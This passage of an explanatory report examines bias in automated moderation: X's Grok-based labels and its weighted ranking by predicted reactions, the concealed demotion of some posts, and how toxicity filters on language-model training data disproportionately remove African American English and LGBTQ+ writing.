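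X did not publish Grok's instructions or its definitions of labels such as "spam" and "low quality". Bekavac and Mayer point out that an undefined label could systematically disadvantage some speakers, and that outsiders have no way to check whether it does. Outsiders would need the definition and accuracy figures for each label.

#### Ranking by predicted reactions

X has since released newer code. In notes from May 2026, X (2026) describes a Grok-based model that predicts how likely a reader is to take each of 15 actions, such as liking a post, replying to it, muting its author or reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. After ranking, another filter removes spam, violence and gore.

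Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply 5 and a report -50. A post with a 5% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.04% chance of a report would score 0.05 + 0.05 - 0.02 = 0.08. Raising the predicted chance of a report by only 0.08 percentage points, to 0.12%, would halve the score to 0.04, even if no toxicity classifier had been applied to the post. The real weights may be quite different.

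This design could reproduce some of the errors of toxicity classifiers through reader reports. If many readers mistake friendly posts in African American English for insults and report them, a model that learns from those reports could rank similar posts lower. X tailors its predictions to each reader, which might limit the damage, since readers who enjoy such posts would still see them. X's notes give no results by dialect or social group, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

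Ranking posts by predicted reactions can also promote hostile ones. 404 Media (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, as saying that predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds, because angry replies counted in a post's favour. Bier said that X then gave predicted replies 15 times as much weight on friends' posts, and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude.

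#### Telling people about demotion

In August 2026 X published more of the code that affects a post's visibility and began testing a tool that shows people any labels that might limit their reach. The company said it wanted people to be able to judge for themselves "whether the system is fair" (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). In September X started telling users when local laws had reduced a post's visibility (Washenko, 2026, *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*).

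The tool may not show every demotion. Onyx Digital's blog post *Demoted, but not labelled* examines how the August code handles spam in replies. A language model rates some replies from 0 to 3, and a zero normally adds a label that can limit the reply's reach. For government accounts and accounts with a high reputation score, the code skips the label but still records the zero for use in ranking. A tool that displays only labels would not show these users the zero. The blogger had not seen the tool's output. This code targets spam, so it is not evidence of errors on dialect or identity terms.

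X left the language model's main instructions out of this release as well. According to a comment in the code, publishing them would make the system easier to game. That is a reasonable concern with spammers, but without the instructions, outsiders can't run the same classifier on a set of test posts.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a specific reason for restricting a post's visibility, including by ranking it lower. It also requires them to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. A single error rate for all posts would not reveal a higher rate for one dialect or language.

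### Filtering the text that trains language models

Toxicity classifiers can also affect people who never use a site that runs one, because some developers use them to filter the text that language models are trained on. The developer scores a large collection of text and discards everything that scores above a threshold. Of the 241 papers on Perspective that Hartmann and colleagues counted, 29 used it to filter training text. Google and DeepMind reported doing so, and the AI company Cohere used a related method.

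Hartmann and colleagues argue that this filtering removes a disproportionate amount of African American English and LGBTQ+ writing, because Perspective over-flags both. They cite a 2021 study by Xu and others but give no percentages.

One of the classifiers that Sap and colleagues trained flagged 26.0% of harmless AAE-like tweets and 4.5% of harmless white-aligned ones. If a developer used it to filter a collection of harmless posts, 2% of them in AAE, it would discard about a quarter of the AAE posts and reduce their share of the collection to about 1.6%. Perspective may have different error rates, and most training text doesn't come from Twitter, so the real loss could be larger or smaller.

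The amount of text a filter removes also depends on the version of the classifier. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a set of web sentences with Perspective. At a threshold of 0.75, the earlier version would have discarded about five times as many of them as the 2023 version. A platform can restore a post that it wrongly hid, but a developer who wrongly discarded training text has to retrain the model to include it. The writers are also unlikely to complain, since they cannot know that a filter rejected their text.

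Testing the finished model may not reveal the loss either. Hartmann and colleagues describe projects that used Perspective both to filter the training text and to grade the resulting model. A model that avoids dialect and reclaimed slurs would do well on such a test, because Perspective tends to give both high toxicity scores.

The missing text could also affect platforms that use language models to moderate posts. A model trained on little harmless AAE may be worse at recognising that an AAE post is friendly. This is plausible but unproven, and AAE may be scarce in the training text even before filtering.

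Developers have good reason to filter, because a model trained on large amounts of abuse may repeat it, often harming the groups that the filter misjudges. A developer could reduce the harm from filtering by asking AAE speakers and LGBTQ+ people to read a sample of the rejected text before discarding it. Perspective's closure won't end the problem, because other classifiers have similar faults. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, treats profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent, according to its documentation.

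### The cost of leaving abuse up

A platform could reduce false positives by making its classifier less sensitive, but the groups that classifiers over-flag are often the ones that suffer most from abuse. Yee and colleagues, discussing Twitter's model, argue that historically marginalized groups have more to gain from a system that limits the spread of harassment because they are harassed more often.

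Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which toxic conversations on Twitter attracted larger and deeper reply chains than other conversations. A feed that ranks posts higher when they get more replies would therefore tend to spread abuse unless another part of the system limited it.

After three girls were murdered in Southport, England, in July 2024, false claims about the attacker's religion and immigration status spread on X within hours, and anti-Muslim and anti-migrant violence followed in several parts of Britain. Amnesty International analysed X's published code and concluded in *X's Recommender System Technical Explainer* (2025) that the platform's design favoured contentious posts over safety and contributed to the danger.

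This is evidence against ranking posts by engagement without adequate safeguards. It doesn't show that a toxicity classifier would have stopped the false claims, because a calmly worded lie about a suspect's religion may not be rude.

Raising a threshold also leaves the classifier's bias in place. If harmless posts in African American English (AAE) tend to score higher than other harmless posts, a higher threshold will spare some of them, but the harmless posts still above it may be disproportionately AAE. More abuse will also get through, including abuse aimed at Black users.

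A platform can soften this trade-off by using different thresholds for different actions. In the earlier invented example of 100 posts, the platform could warn users whose posts score above 0.5 and exclude only posts above 0.9 from recommendations. It would issue warnings for 18 toxic posts and 16 harmless ones, and exclude eight toxic posts and no harmless ones. The other 12 toxic posts could still be recommended unless users changed them after a warning.

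Yee and colleagues also recommend giving users more control, because people disagree about what counts as harmful. Someone who dislikes swearing could choose a strict filter, while someone who follows drag performers could choose a loose one. But a strict filter would still hide friendly posts in AAE from the people who chose it, so the classifier would still need to make fewer mistakes.
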